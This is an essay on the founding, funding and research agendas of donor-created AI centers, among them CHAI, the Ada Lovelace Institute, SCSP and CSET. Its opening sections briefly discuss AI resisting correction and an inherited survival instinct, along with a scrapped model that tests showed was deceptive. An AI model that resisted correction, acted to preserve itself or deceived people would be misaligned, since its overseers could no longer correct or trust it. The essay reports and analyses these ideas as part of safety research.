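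Another CHAI method, inverse reward design, offers a partial answer. The machine treats the goal its programmers wrote down as imperfect evidence of what they want, and relies on it less in situations they probably didn't have in mind. Its uncertainty then includes the possibility that the programmers made a mistake. Carey anticipates this kind of reply, arguing that a machine that allows for some kinds of error will still resist correction when it meets another kind, and that no computer can reason about every possible error. Carey has the stronger case against relying on the theorem to stop a real system, and the theorem is more useful as a statement of what designers would have to get right.

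*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies another limit on machines that learn by watching people. When the same action is best for two different goals, a machine that sees it can't be certain which goal the person has, even if the person never makes mistakes. This strengthens the original case for teaching, in which people choose their actions partly to show what they want.

### Larger games and language models

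For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. The number of possible moves the first method had to consider grew exponentially with the number of goals the person might have. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that exponential factor and the need to assume that the person was perfectly rational. But *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier studies had mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. It applied techniques that other researchers had developed for playing games to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

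The theory was also slow to develop. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell coauthored, came out ten years after the original model. It provided the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for a person and a machine who play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair will do at least about 63 percent as well as the best joint strategy they could have chosen in hindsight. The guarantee approaches that level slowly, and halving the remaining shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a higher percentage is computationally intractable.

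Meanwhile, AI companies built language models by training them to predict text and then, typically, adjusting them using people's ratings of their answers. Like CHAI's approach, this method treats human behavior as evidence of what people want, but it usually leaves out the explicit uncertainty about the person's goals that the off-switch result depends on.

CHAI responded partly by studying the weaknesses of such systems. Its researchers found a simple strategy that beats Go programs stronger than any human player, and Russell said no human would fall for it. He took the result as a warning about deep learning in general, including language models, which carry out their tasks "according to unknown principles". Students also wrote about language models and studied how machines should learn from several people who know different amounts.

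Russell still held his original argument in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he had first used the term "goal alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He thought the term had led people to believe that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he called unattainable. In an assistance game, the machine never needs to know this exactly. Russell also wanted governments to certify models before companies could sell them, as they do with airliners.

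In New Delhi the following month, he said that AI that learns from humans is picking up their survival instinct, which could give it a reason to act against people first if it faced a threat, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026). This fits the original model less well, because the 2016 paper on the off switch explained self-preservation as something a rational machine works out from its goal, without any instinct. If a language model instead copies the instinct from human writing, making the model uncertain about a person's goals may not remove the instinct.

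Leading laboratories do not appear to train their main models by solving assistance games. They could hardly have done so before 2025, because the games that had been solved were so small. CHAI has a broader claim to influence because its researchers showed in 2020 that many existing methods for learning from people, including several from other safety groups, can be described as special cases of an assistance game. This is useful to theorists, but a laboratory already using one of those methods would not have had to change anything.

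### The planned topics and the actual ones

CHAI pursued much of what the 2016 grant page listed, though unevenly. Its researchers worked extensively on inferring people's goals, mostly from demonstrations, physical corrections and imperfectly specified rewards. None of the 14 outputs that Russell featured in 2020 is about learning from text and video, which the grant page had also mentioned, or about goals that contain vague words such as "health" or "death".

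Human inconsistency received much more attention. In several papers, CHAI researchers replaced the perfectly rational person of the early theory with models closer to how people really decide, and in others they examined what happens when such a model is wrong. To address conflicts between people, CHAI extended the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about combining individuals' preferences to cover people who also disagree about the facts. A later paper studied how to stop recommender systems, the software that selects what people see on social media, from changing their users' preferences. This is close to the grant page's question about the long-term stability of values.

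CHAI also studied subjects that the grant page had not listed. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student, and his colleagues showed in 2020 that apparently reliable systems for controlling simulated bodies could fail badly against an opponent trained to exploit them. The Go result came from the same line of work. Other researchers tried to make neural networks more modular and therefore easier to understand. In October 2022 CHAI held a workshop on provably safe AI with 51 participants. It was CHAI's first workshop with government funding, which came from the National Science Foundation.

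By 2023 CHAI had done at least some work on robustness, interpretability and proofs of safety, the three subjects on Karnofsky's 2016 list that were missing from its original plan. This change is very weak evidence of pressure from the donor, because these subjects had become popular throughout AI safety by then and students had their own reasons to choose them.

CHAI's stated aim hardly changed. CHAI (2022) describes it as to "reorient AI research towards provably beneficial systems", the same words it had used two years earlier. Individual researchers had considerable freedom within that aim. Critch and Krueger's survey covers 29 research directions and focuses especially on interactions among many AI systems, which a game with one person and one machine leaves out. Critch also brought to CHAI his work on a theorem about cooperation between computer programs, which he had started at MIRI.

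The founding group was less unified than the grant page may have suggested. Russell's list of outputs from the first four years omits the work of the satellite groups at Cornell and Michigan. Affiliated researchers published on legal markets and diagnosing hepatitis B. CHAI's *Our People* lists newer faculty such as Emma Pierson, who also belongs to Berkeley's program in computational precision health. Some of this work would have happened in the same form without CHAI.

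Assistance games have also attracted people who don't share Russell's fears. Michael Jordan, a prominent Berkeley computer scientist, co-wrote the 2026 paper on learning algorithms. In an interview that October, he described superintelligence as a science-fiction term and said it is very harmful for such ideas to dominate public debate (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). CHAI wanted its model to spread beyond people who worried about existential risk, and in this case it did, though Jordan's interest may have nothing to do with safety.

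### Students and other influence

By September 2020 CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 25 doctoral students and a staff of five. In the year to April 2023 its students published 32 papers. Such counts are a weak measure of influence, and the lists behind them can include duplicates. The 2023 list of Russell's publications has 13 entries, but the Go paper appears twice, as a conference paper and as a preprint. None of the other titles mentions assistance games, although a few of the papers are about learning rewards or cooperation.

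The careers of CHAI's graduates are better evidence. In 2020, Russell named four former students whom CHAI considered likely to contribute a great deal to AI safety. Dorsa Sadigh had become a professor at Stanford and Jaime Fisac at Princeton, while Hadfield-Menell was about to join MIT and Rohin Shah was about to join DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Another four finished their doctorates in the year to April 2023. Andrea Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, Gleave went to FAR.ai, a new AI safety research organization, and Paria Rashidinejad stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher. Four of the eight became professors, who can train students of their own.

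CHAI can't take full credit for these careers. Sadigh finished in 2017, less than a year and a half after the center opened, and came from another professor's laboratory. Berkeley's AI students often get good jobs anyway. CHAI's influence on Shah is clearer, because he had been working on programming language theory and switched to AI safety when he joined the center in 2017. He then started a newsletter that had summarized almost 1,500 papers on AI safety by 2020. As far as CHAI knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university hired as a professor after a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. That suggests CHAI had helped to make the subject respectable, which was one of Open Philanthropy's main reasons for funding it.

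CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it was online. A little over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. This is encouraging, but the changes were self-reported, and CHAI had invited people largely on the recommendation of earlier participants, who would tend to suggest colleagues already interested in the subject.

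Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, probably reached far more people. It was in use at almost 1,500 universities, and its 2020 edition explains the risks of the standard model and the basic ideas behind CHAI's alternative. Russell also presented these to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). He would surely have revised the textbook without CHAI, though he might have had less research to include.

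CHAI influenced government largely through Russell, who met officials from many countries after the release of ChatGPT. In CHAI's own account, Russell reports that he was instrumental in getting recommender systems classified as "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a draft. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, helped write a brief to the US Supreme Court about social media algorithms, and the brief came up in oral argument. Stray and his co-authors wanted platforms to be liable for contributing to harm, whatever kind of algorithm they used.

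### Did the forecast come true?

CHAI opened on August 29, 2016, so Open Philanthropy's two-year forecast ran to the end of August 2018. Open Philanthropy had given even odds that CHAI would by then have both a reasonably good reputation and annual spending of at least $2 million. It does not appear to have published the result.

The part of the forecast about reputation very probably came true. By the summer of 2018 CHAI's researchers had published papers at several of the most selective AI conferences, including work on assistance games, the off switch and inverse reward design. One favorable adviser was enough to fulfill the forecast, and Open Philanthropy later renewed its support.

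The spending part of the forecast is harder to judge. CHAI had 25 doctoral students in 2020, each costing more than $60,000 a year, so it would have spent over $1.5 million on students alone if it had paid for all of them. Salaries for staff and postdoctoral researchers could easily have brought the total to $2 million. But 2020 was two years after the deadline, and CHAI was clearly smaller in 2018. Doctoral students also often have fellowships or teaching jobs that pay part of their costs. Without accounts for 2018, the forecast as a whole remains unresolved, and outsiders can't use it to check how well Open Philanthropy had judged the grant.

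### Agreement from the start

Open Philanthropy had little reason to pressure CHAI. Russell already shared the funder's main worries and had a research program when the grant arrived. They also agreed that AI safety should become a normal part of AI research. CHAI sent most of its papers to mainstream conferences because Russell did not want its ideas confined to "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community".

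The social circles of CHAI and Open Philanthropy also overlapped. CHAI's students and staff advised newcomers at conferences on effective altruism, the movement to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Open Philanthropy drew many of its ideas from the same movement. CHAI said openly that it wanted to connect with researchers who were beginning to share its moral concerns about existential risk. A donor with the same concerns could expect such a center to recruit people the donor would approve of, even if it played no part in hiring.

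This makes CHAI's independence difficult to assess, because researchers who already agree with their donor never test how it would respond to disagreement. CHAI did work on subjects outside the donor's main concern with advanced AI, including social media and a ban on autonomous weapons, and it highlighted this work in its progress reports. Open Philanthropy evidently tolerated it, which is better evidence of CHAI's freedom than its papers on assistance games, though none of this work directly challenged the donor's views.

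## Centers founded by donors with other aims, 2017 to 2021

Russell and Open Philanthropy agreed about the dangers of AI before it funded his work. Such early agreement might be specific to donors who worry about existential risk, because few people shared that worry in 2016 and many of them knew each other. Between 2017 and 2021, donors with different concerns also paid for new AI programs. Some worried about the harm that algorithms were already doing, one spoke of ethics, and another wanted the United States to compete better with other countries.

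### A fund for two existing centers

In January 2017, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and several philanthropies created the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Hoffman gave $10 million, as did Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam had set up. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, gave $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each.

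The donors gave their reasons in Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), and none of them mentioned extinction. Hoffman said AI could affect education, transportation, health care and criminal justice while the data and code behind its decisions stayed largely invisible. Knight's president, Alberto Ibargüen, said that "even algorithms have parents" and inherit their values, and that the donors wanted to influence the outcome.

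These donors chose two existing centers: the MIT Media Lab, then under Joi Ito, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which the law professor Jonathan Zittrain had co-founded. The donors created the fund, but neither center was funder-initiated. The Miami Foundation held the money, and the three largest donors and the two centers formed a governing board to distribute it.

According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*, the first awards, of $7.6 million, went to the two centers and seven smaller organizations around the world. The centers therefore helped to govern a fund that paid them. This gave them more say over the money than CHAI had over Open Philanthropy's, but it was also an obvious conflict of interest.

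Ibargüen explained in MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* that the awards concentrated on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. These topics seem to closely match the donors' own interests, since Knight funds journalism and Hoffman had named transportation and criminal justice. But they were also among the most discussed uses of AI in 2017, so the scholars might well have picked them anyway.

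Both anchor centers were older than the $27 million fund and had other supporters, so neither faced the problem of continuing without its founding money, as CHAI would when its founding grant ran out. The donors created no research institution that would have this problem.

### Nuffield's institute in London

The Nuffield Foundation, which the British car manufacturer Lord Nuffield established in 1943, mainly funds research on education, welfare and justice. In March 2018 it announced the Ada Lovelace Institute, usually called Ada, to study how data and AI affect society. The foundation committed £5 million over five years (about $7 million at the time), somewhat more than CHAI's founding grant.

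Colette Bowe, one of the trustees, gave two reasons for acting then. A self-driving car had just killed a pedestrian for the first time, and newspapers were reporting that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data. Bowe said the public often scrutinized such technology only after something went wrong, and the trustees wanted the discussion to come earlier.

The foundation did much of the planning itself. Imogen Parker, who ran its program on justice, rights and digital society, led the development of the new institution, according to Centre for Science and Policy's *Imogen Parker*, and later became Ada's head of policy. Nuffield also spent six months assembling partners, including the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI), the technology trade association techUK, and Omidyar Network, which had helped start the American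 fund the year before.

Nuffield announced the institute before choosing anyone to run it. It then appointed Sir Alan Wilson, a former chief executive of the Turing Institute, as executive chair. Nuffield Foundation's *Sir Alan Wilson appointed Executive Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* mentions an outside recruitment firm. Settling the subject and structure first and then filling the leader's post was nearly the reverse of Karnofsky's advice to bet on a person. Nuffield later took the same approach when it appointed Gaia Marcus as director after an open recruitment.

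The Ada Lovelace Institute's early agenda was about fairness. In *Our Strategy 2019–2020* (2020), it stated as a core belief that the benefits of data and AI "must be justly and equitably distributed", and it warned of new imbalances of power. These were still its main concerns seven years after its founding. Under its *Strategy 2025–28* (2025), staff study what the public wants from AI, how well AI works in public services, how to give companies a reason to manage risks, and how to spread power more widely. In that strategy, the institute treats the view of AI as an existential threat as one of several incomplete accounts, and objects that people who hold that view let future dangers overshadow present harms.

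### Schwarzman's gift to Oxford

Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the private equity firm Blackstone, gave the University of Oxford £150 million in June 2019. Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019) reports that it was Oxford's largest gift since the Renaissance. Besides AI ethics, the gift also paid for a building to bring all of the university's humanities subjects together, and the Institute for Ethics in AI is only one of the occupants. The institute's own budget therefore can't be inferred from the £150 million, although newspapers often described the gift as money for AI ethics, as Kirka did in *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies* (2019).

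Schwarzman had already made an even larger gift to MIT for AI. He thought AI could do a great deal of good but that most governments were "utterly unprepared" for it, according to Jewish News' *US private equity boss donates £150m to Oxford University for AI research*. Oxford placed the institute in its philosophy faculty, and the first academic team consisted of seven philosophers. It recruited the first director, John Tasioulas, from King's College London, where he had run a center for politics, philosophy and law. A donor worried about unprepared governments could instead have funded policy advice, as Open Philanthropy did the same year when it funded CSET in Washington.

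The institute opened in February 2021, twenty months after the gift, with a discussion of AI in a democratic culture. Oxford University's *Institute for Ethics in AI* has two large themes, human rights and democracy, and also argues that serious work on AI needs a grounding in philosophy and the humanities. These themes fit the donor's stated concern only loosely and are much closer to the work of Tasioulas, a legal philosopher who had written a good deal about human rights.

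### Schmidt's think tank

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for three years. Congress had created the commission to advise the government. It closed in October 2021, and within days Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank in Arlington, Virginia. The team behind the commission's 756-page report continued its work there with Schmidt's backing, according to *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021).

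In SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), Schmidt said his public service had convinced him that the United States needed to "think, organize and compete in significantly new ways". He did not name China in the announcement, although competition with China had been one of the commission's main subjects. He also did not say how much he would spend or for how long.

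Schmidt made himself chair and appointed Ylli Bajraktari, who had directed the commission's staff, as chief executive. His advisers, whom he called "my friends and colleagues", included Robert Work, who had led the commission with him, and three other veterans of defense policy from both parties.

Schmidt's project was modeled on the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller started in 1956 with Henry Kissinger in charge. The Rockefeller project was separate from the Rockefeller Foundation's grants to universities and more overtly political. Kissinger endorsed Schmidt's version at age 98.

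SCSP has no university host. It is a private foundation and a subsidiary of another of Schmidt's foundations, which gives him about as much control as the law allows. Three weeks after the launch, Schmidt chaired a meeting at which the advisers went through the staff's draft research plans (SCSP, 2021). In September 2022 he and Robert Work presented the project's report on American competitiveness to journalists (Cyber Media Forum, *Dr. Eric Schmidt, chair of the Board of Advisors, and Robert Work*, 2022). SCSP was still operating in the spring of 2025.

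### Whether the agendas followed the motives

In all four cases the early agenda fitted what the donor had said, though at Oxford only in a general way. Ada and SCSP show this best because they disagree so sharply. SCSP exists to help the United States win a technological competition, while Ada's strategy lists the idea of a global AI "arms race" first among the obstacles to making AI work for people and society. Each institution's position was predictable from its founder's announcement, and neither founder was mainly concerned with existential risk. The agreement between Russell and Open Philanthropy therefore looks normal for a center started by a funder, since a donor who picks a subject will usually hire or fund people who already care about it.

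I don't think the four cases support a much stronger conclusion than that. In each, the donor had announced a motive, and donors announce motives at launches, when they have already seen the plans. Hoffman's statement and the first outline of the fund's work appeared in the same press release, so they were unlikely to clash. A better test is whether an agenda stays close to the donor's concerns after the launch. Ada's did for seven years, but Nuffield's trustees supervised it throughout.

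The centers' work matched their donors' aims most closely where the donors kept a role in decisions. Schmidt reviewed research plans himself, and Hoffman, Omidyar Network and Knight sat on the board that made the awards. Schwarzman let Oxford choose the people, and its philosophers chose themes he had not obviously asked for. In this respect CHAI is more like the Oxford institute than like SCSP, since Russell ran the center and Open Philanthropy did not sit on a board above him.

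Existential-risk donors may differ from other donors more in how they recruit. Nuffield could run an open search because many qualified people in Britain cared about fairness and data. In 2016 Open Philanthropy knew of only one senior computer scientist with the concerns it was looking for. But a small pool of candidates can't fully explain why donors rely on acquaintances, because Schmidt chose colleagues from his commission even though many people in Washington work on national security.

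### A center inside its funder

Ada is legally part of the Nuffield Foundation, which calls it "semi-autonomous" and employs its staff. Ada has its own governing board, but the foundation appoints the members, and they do not have the legal (fiduciary) duties of charity trustees. Their job is to protect Ada's independence and values "within frameworks set by the Trustees", according to Nuffield Foundation's *2025 Annual report and financial statements* (2026). Because Nuffield is both donor and host, it could presumably close Ada or replace its director on its own. By contrast, Open Philanthropy could refuse CHAI another grant but could not dismiss anyone at Berkeley.

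In return, Ada gets unusually secure money. Nuffield renewed its funding in 2021, and Ada spent £2.9 million in 2025, nearly three times the yearly average of the founding commitment before inflation. The value of this support is easiest to see in the last two years of accounts:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's total spending | £3.23 million | £2.87 million |
| Spending from unrestricted funds, nearly all Nuffield's own | £1.62 million | £2.17 million |
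| New outside grants and donations for Ada | £1.86 million | £0.38 million |

New outside funding for Ada fell by 80 percent, but its total spending fell by only 11 percent because Nuffield put in more of its own money. The foundation's financial review describes both as rising, but its accounts show that both fell. Some of the drop in grants may reflect timing, since a charity can record a grant in one year and spend it over several. A freestanding institute would still have had to worry about such a year, whereas Ada belongs to a foundation with £596 million in investments. Ada also became more dependent on the foundation, as the unrestricted share of its spending rose from half to three-quarters.

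Ada's recent work also reflects the foundation's interests. Ada and Nuffield jointly studied AI in schools, and Ada has contributed to the foundation's programs on young people and on the justice system. Education and justice are two of Nuffield's oldest subjects. Nuffield says its centers work within the framework of its strategic review, so the overlap is probably not a coincidence, though schools and courts are also obvious subjects for anyone studying AI and the public.

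The arrangement's effect on Ada's credibility is harder to judge. The Nuffield Foundation says in its *Annual report and financial statements 2024* (2024) that a parliamentary committee invited Ada to advise on how the government buys AI, and that the European Union's AI Act includes more than half of Ada's recommendations. The overlap with the AI Act doesn't show that Ada persuaded the legislators, because many groups were lobbying for similar provisions, and Russell claims credit for part of an earlier draft of the same law. The invitation is better evidence, because the members of Parliament had other experts to choose from and apparently did not mind that a foundation owned Ada.

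They may not have minded because most people who distrust AI research are worried about technology companies. In *Our funders*, the Ada Lovelace Institute describes itself as independent of government, universities and the private sector, but does not claim to be independent of Nuffield. It also has ties to industry. The trade association techUK was a founding partner, and Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Professor Shannon Vallor appointed to Oversight Board of the Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that Nuffield appointed board members from Google DeepMind and the consulting firm Accenture. Nuffield's investments are mostly in global shares, which almost certainly include some of the companies Ada studies. Ada still criticizes the market power of large technology companies in its strategy, which suggests these ties have not silenced it. There is no comparable evidence about whether it could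 criticize Nuffield.

SCSP also sits inside its donor's structure, but Schmidt has business interests in technology and chairs the project himself, and critics have attacked his influence in Washington. Keeping a center in-house therefore does not determine its credibility. Nuffield probably gained more than it lost by keeping Ada in-house, because it sells no AI and had run a respected bioethics council since 1991. A technology billionaire who copied the structure could not expect the same trust. Nuffield can also make an in-house center less dependent on it by sharing the funding. It splits the cost of the bioethics council equally with the Wellcome Trust and the government-funded Medical Research Council, but has no such arrangement for Ada.

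## The founding of CSET, 2018 to 2019

Open Philanthropy's case for CSET depended heavily on Jason Matheny, whereas Nuffield had planned its institute before looking for a leader. Georgetown announced the center on February 28, 2019 (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy staff member who investigated the grant, had also written its study of how fields grow. Open Philanthropy dates the award to January 2019 but counted it in its review of 2018, so much of the planning presumably took place that year.

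### Danzig's warning

In August 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $260,000 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, could revise and publish his draft manuscript. The money also covered a workshop and about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Helen Toner, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy said it made the grant mainly because it broadly agreed with Danzig's concerns. It also thought American security officials would listen to someone with his experience.

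The manuscript became CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). Danzig accepted that the American military had strong reasons to want better technology than its rivals, but he argued that superiority is not the same as security. Pursuing it could deter deliberate attacks while increasing the risk that someone loses control. Superior weapons can't deter accidents, and new technology tends to spread quickly to other countries, which may spend less on safety. As more countries operate complicated systems that interact, the systems' behavior becomes harder to predict. Danzig compared the result to "loading increasing numbers of bullets into increasing numbers of revolvers" held to humanity's head, in a passage quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*.

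The Pentagon's usual answer was that a human would always make the final decision to use lethal force. Danzig thought it would probably be too late by the time a decision reached that person, according to Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018). He wanted engineers to design safeguards from the start and the military to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks. His most demanding proposal, in his view, was for the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents through shared reporting systems, common contingency plans and treaties.

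Open Philanthropy used Danzig's argument to explain why it was funding CSET. It agreed that national security and foreign policy officials were often too focused on superiority, and it thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects. These are properties of a whole system that can't be found in any single part. Danzig's example was the First World War, which he saw as emerging from how countries had adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy's examples were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. It thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make all these risks much worse, and that officials who understood the danger might avoid it.

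Open Philanthropy had paid Danzig to finish his report, so the report was not independent support for the CSET grant. A footnote on the grant page discloses only that Open Philanthropy "funded outreach about the report". Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* records another grant of $400,352, made in September 2018 to spread Danzig's ideas. But Danzig had written a draft before the first grant, so he had evidently reached his conclusions without the donor's help.

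### Why fund advice

A donor with these fears could have campaigned for a particular law or treaty instead of opening a think tank. Open Philanthropy was reluctant to do so because it often could not tell whether a policy would do good or harm, as Muehlhauser later explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

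Muehlhauser called this sign uncertainty and thought it could greatly reduce the value of a grant. Suppose a grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 30 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 10. Open Philanthropy therefore often paid for research, training and advice, which could help officials whichever policies turned out to be wise. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a better-informed official may become better at pursuing superiority.

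Muehlhauser took his example of what such work can achieve from nuclear policy. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the Soviet Union's weapons. Its work included a study by Ashton Carter and others at Harvard, where the Ford Foundation had paid for an arms-control center. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and then helped draft their law to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser offered the example only as an illustration and said Open Philanthropy might never fund anything as effective.

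Muehlhauser told Inside Philanthropy that his team had noticed a lot of demand in Washington for advice about AI over the previous couple of years. Matheny recalled in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny* that he had made high-stakes decisions in government about which technologies to develop and which to guard against, usually with less data and analysis than he wanted. Even so, few people expected an organization of CSET's size. Toner remembers people asking, "A whole organization? Like, four people?", according to ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025).

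### Choosing Matheny

Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds the development of new technology for the American intelligence agencies, from 2015 to 2018. He co-chaired the task force that wrote the federal government's 2016 plan for AI research and was a member of the national commission on AI that Eric Schmidt chaired. His earlier employers included Oxford University, the World Bank and the Center for Biosecurity, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*.

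Open Philanthropy checked Matheny's reputation through several conversations with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, which it described as effectively reference checks. The conversations were on background, so it could use what people said but not name them. It concluded that these leaders respected Matheny and considered him well informed. Outsiders can't tell how many people it asked or whether any of them had doubts. The checks also covered only one of the relevant questions, whether officials would listen to him.

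The donor judged for itself whether Matheny shared its concerns, and considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. As evidence that he shared its interest in doing good cost-effectively, it cited his years in global health and his part in founding New Harvest, a nonprofit that promotes animal products made without animals. As with Russell, it believed that nobody else combined professional standing and concern about AI so well, and it published no list of other candidates.

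Open Philanthropy and Matheny also shared contacts. When CNAS launched Danzig's report in June 2018, Jeff Alstott, an IARPA program manager, was on the panel. Danzig was an adviser to the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, where Matheny had once worked. Few people in Washington knew both AI and national security well, so some overlap was unsurprising, but Open Philanthropy was again choosing from a small circle.

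The founding team came mostly from government and universities. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had co-directed an office at IARPA. William Hannas had been the CIA's lead analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source branch, which works from public information. James Baker had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, and Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy planning at the Pentagon. Ben Buchanan already taught at Georgetown. Most of them seem like people a former IARPA director would recruit. Toner is the only one whose biography on the grant page includes a job at Open Philanthropy.

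### Who proposed the center

Inside Philanthropy reported in March 2019 that "the concept for CSET came from" Matheny. The article doesn't give a source, but the reporter had interviewed Muehlhauser, who was in a position to know. Muehlhauser also had some reason to credit Matheny, since a new think tank would not want officials to see it as a donor's project.

Toner gave a slightly different account that summer in a podcast interview, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). She named three things that got CSET started: the demand for information about AI, Matheny's being able to "come in and lead it", and Georgetown's willingness to host it. Her phrase about Matheny is consistent with a plan that already existed and needed a leader, but she may have been speaking loosely. The podcast's publisher, 80,000 Hours, also received money from Open Philanthropy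 and disclosed this to listeners.

Toner may have missed the earliest discussions. She had left Open Philanthropy and was spending nine months of 2018 in Beijing, studying Mandarin and China's AI industry, when she heard about the job at CSET. She describes it as a chance to work with Matheny at Georgetown, so the plan may already have included him and the university. She became director of strategy and plans. Her move gave the center a close personal tie to its donor, but nothing in her account suggests that Open Philanthropy sent her.

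Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, made a stronger claim, telling Toner in 2025 that CSET "only exists because of" Matheny. In his view, donors like Open Philanthropy had not been thinking about the security risks of China's progress in AI, and only someone they trusted could have persuaded them. Toner neither endorsed nor rejected this. Schneider is at most partly right. Open Philanthropy was paying for work on national security by 2017, and Karnofsky had wanted institutions with policy expertise since 2016. But Danzig's subject was the loss of control, and a large center with its own China specialists went considerably further.

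Matheny most likely proposed CSET to a donor that already wanted a center like it. If so, Open Philanthropy played a more passive role in founding CSET than in founding CHAI. Open Philanthropy later wrote that its 2019 support had "incubated" CSET, which could mean that its staff helped plan the center or only that it provided the money. But very few donors would have given a new AI policy center $55 million, so Matheny almost certainly developed his proposal with Open Philanthropy in mind.

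### Why Georgetown

Berkeley was the obvious home for CHAI because Russell was already a professor there, but Matheny's team had a choice of hosts. Georgetown University said in its announcement that it was chosen over several other top-25 universities to host the center, but did not say who made the decision.

Matheny chose Georgetown mostly for its access to government. The School of Foreign Service had well-known security programs and many alumni in policy jobs, and CSET's offices would be next to the Capitol. He also thought Georgetown gave more attention to the ethical and legal consequences of technology than universities that concentrated on engineering. Toner said the enthusiasm of the school's dean, Joel Hellman, made the center much easier to start. Georgetown also had experience with a donor-funded center, the bioethics institute that the Kennedy Foundation had paid for in 1971.

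Georgetown's name also helped CSET hire. Toner said it reassured recruits, who were taking a risk by joining an organization that was still working out what it was doing. The Center for Global Development had reassured its first recruits mainly with the size of Ed Scott's pledge, while CSET could offer both a large pledge and a famous university.

CSET decided to work almost entirely on AI for its first two years. Matheny said that demand for analysis had grown much faster than supply. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that the founders had considered biotechnology but did not want to compete with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which they admired. If AI proved a fad, they could move on to another subject. These reasons are sensible, but the grant also came from Open Philanthropy's program on AI risk, which would have had little reason to pay for a center on biotechnology.

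### Ten times the CHAI grant

CSET's founding grant averaged $11 million a year for five years, about ten times CHAI's, which also covered five years. Inside Philanthropy put Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI risk at a little over $110 million, so the CSET grant was about half of that total. Wiblin called it Open Philanthropy's largest grant so far on any subject.

Open Philanthropy said the grant was so large partly because a new center needs a long commitment. CHAI's grant was also for five years, so the length of the commitment can't fully explain the size. The bigger difference was that CSET's grant paid for more of the center. Russell and his colleagues already had university posts and some other funding, whereas CSET had to hire most of its staff. For the 30 people it had or planned to have in the summer of 2019, $11 million a year came to about $367,000 each, which left plenty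 of room to grow.

The same money could have started ten centers of CHAI's size. If each had a 10% chance of success, as in Karnofsky's example of hits-based giving, a single center with a 50% chance would have to do twice as much good as one successful small center to match the combined expected value of the ten. Open Philanthropy could reasonably reply that it did not know of ten people like Matheny. It called CSET the best chance it expected to have for some time to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of.

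CHAI was meant to make AI safety a normal subject for researchers and students, who might take decades to affect how anyone builds AI, while CSET was meant to reach officials directly. CSET had three main goals: to assess technology around the world, especially in countries that concerned American policymakers; to give policymakers reports and briefings with practical options; and to prepare its staff and students for important policy jobs. Only the last goal, training people, resembles what Open Philanthropy wanted from CHAI.

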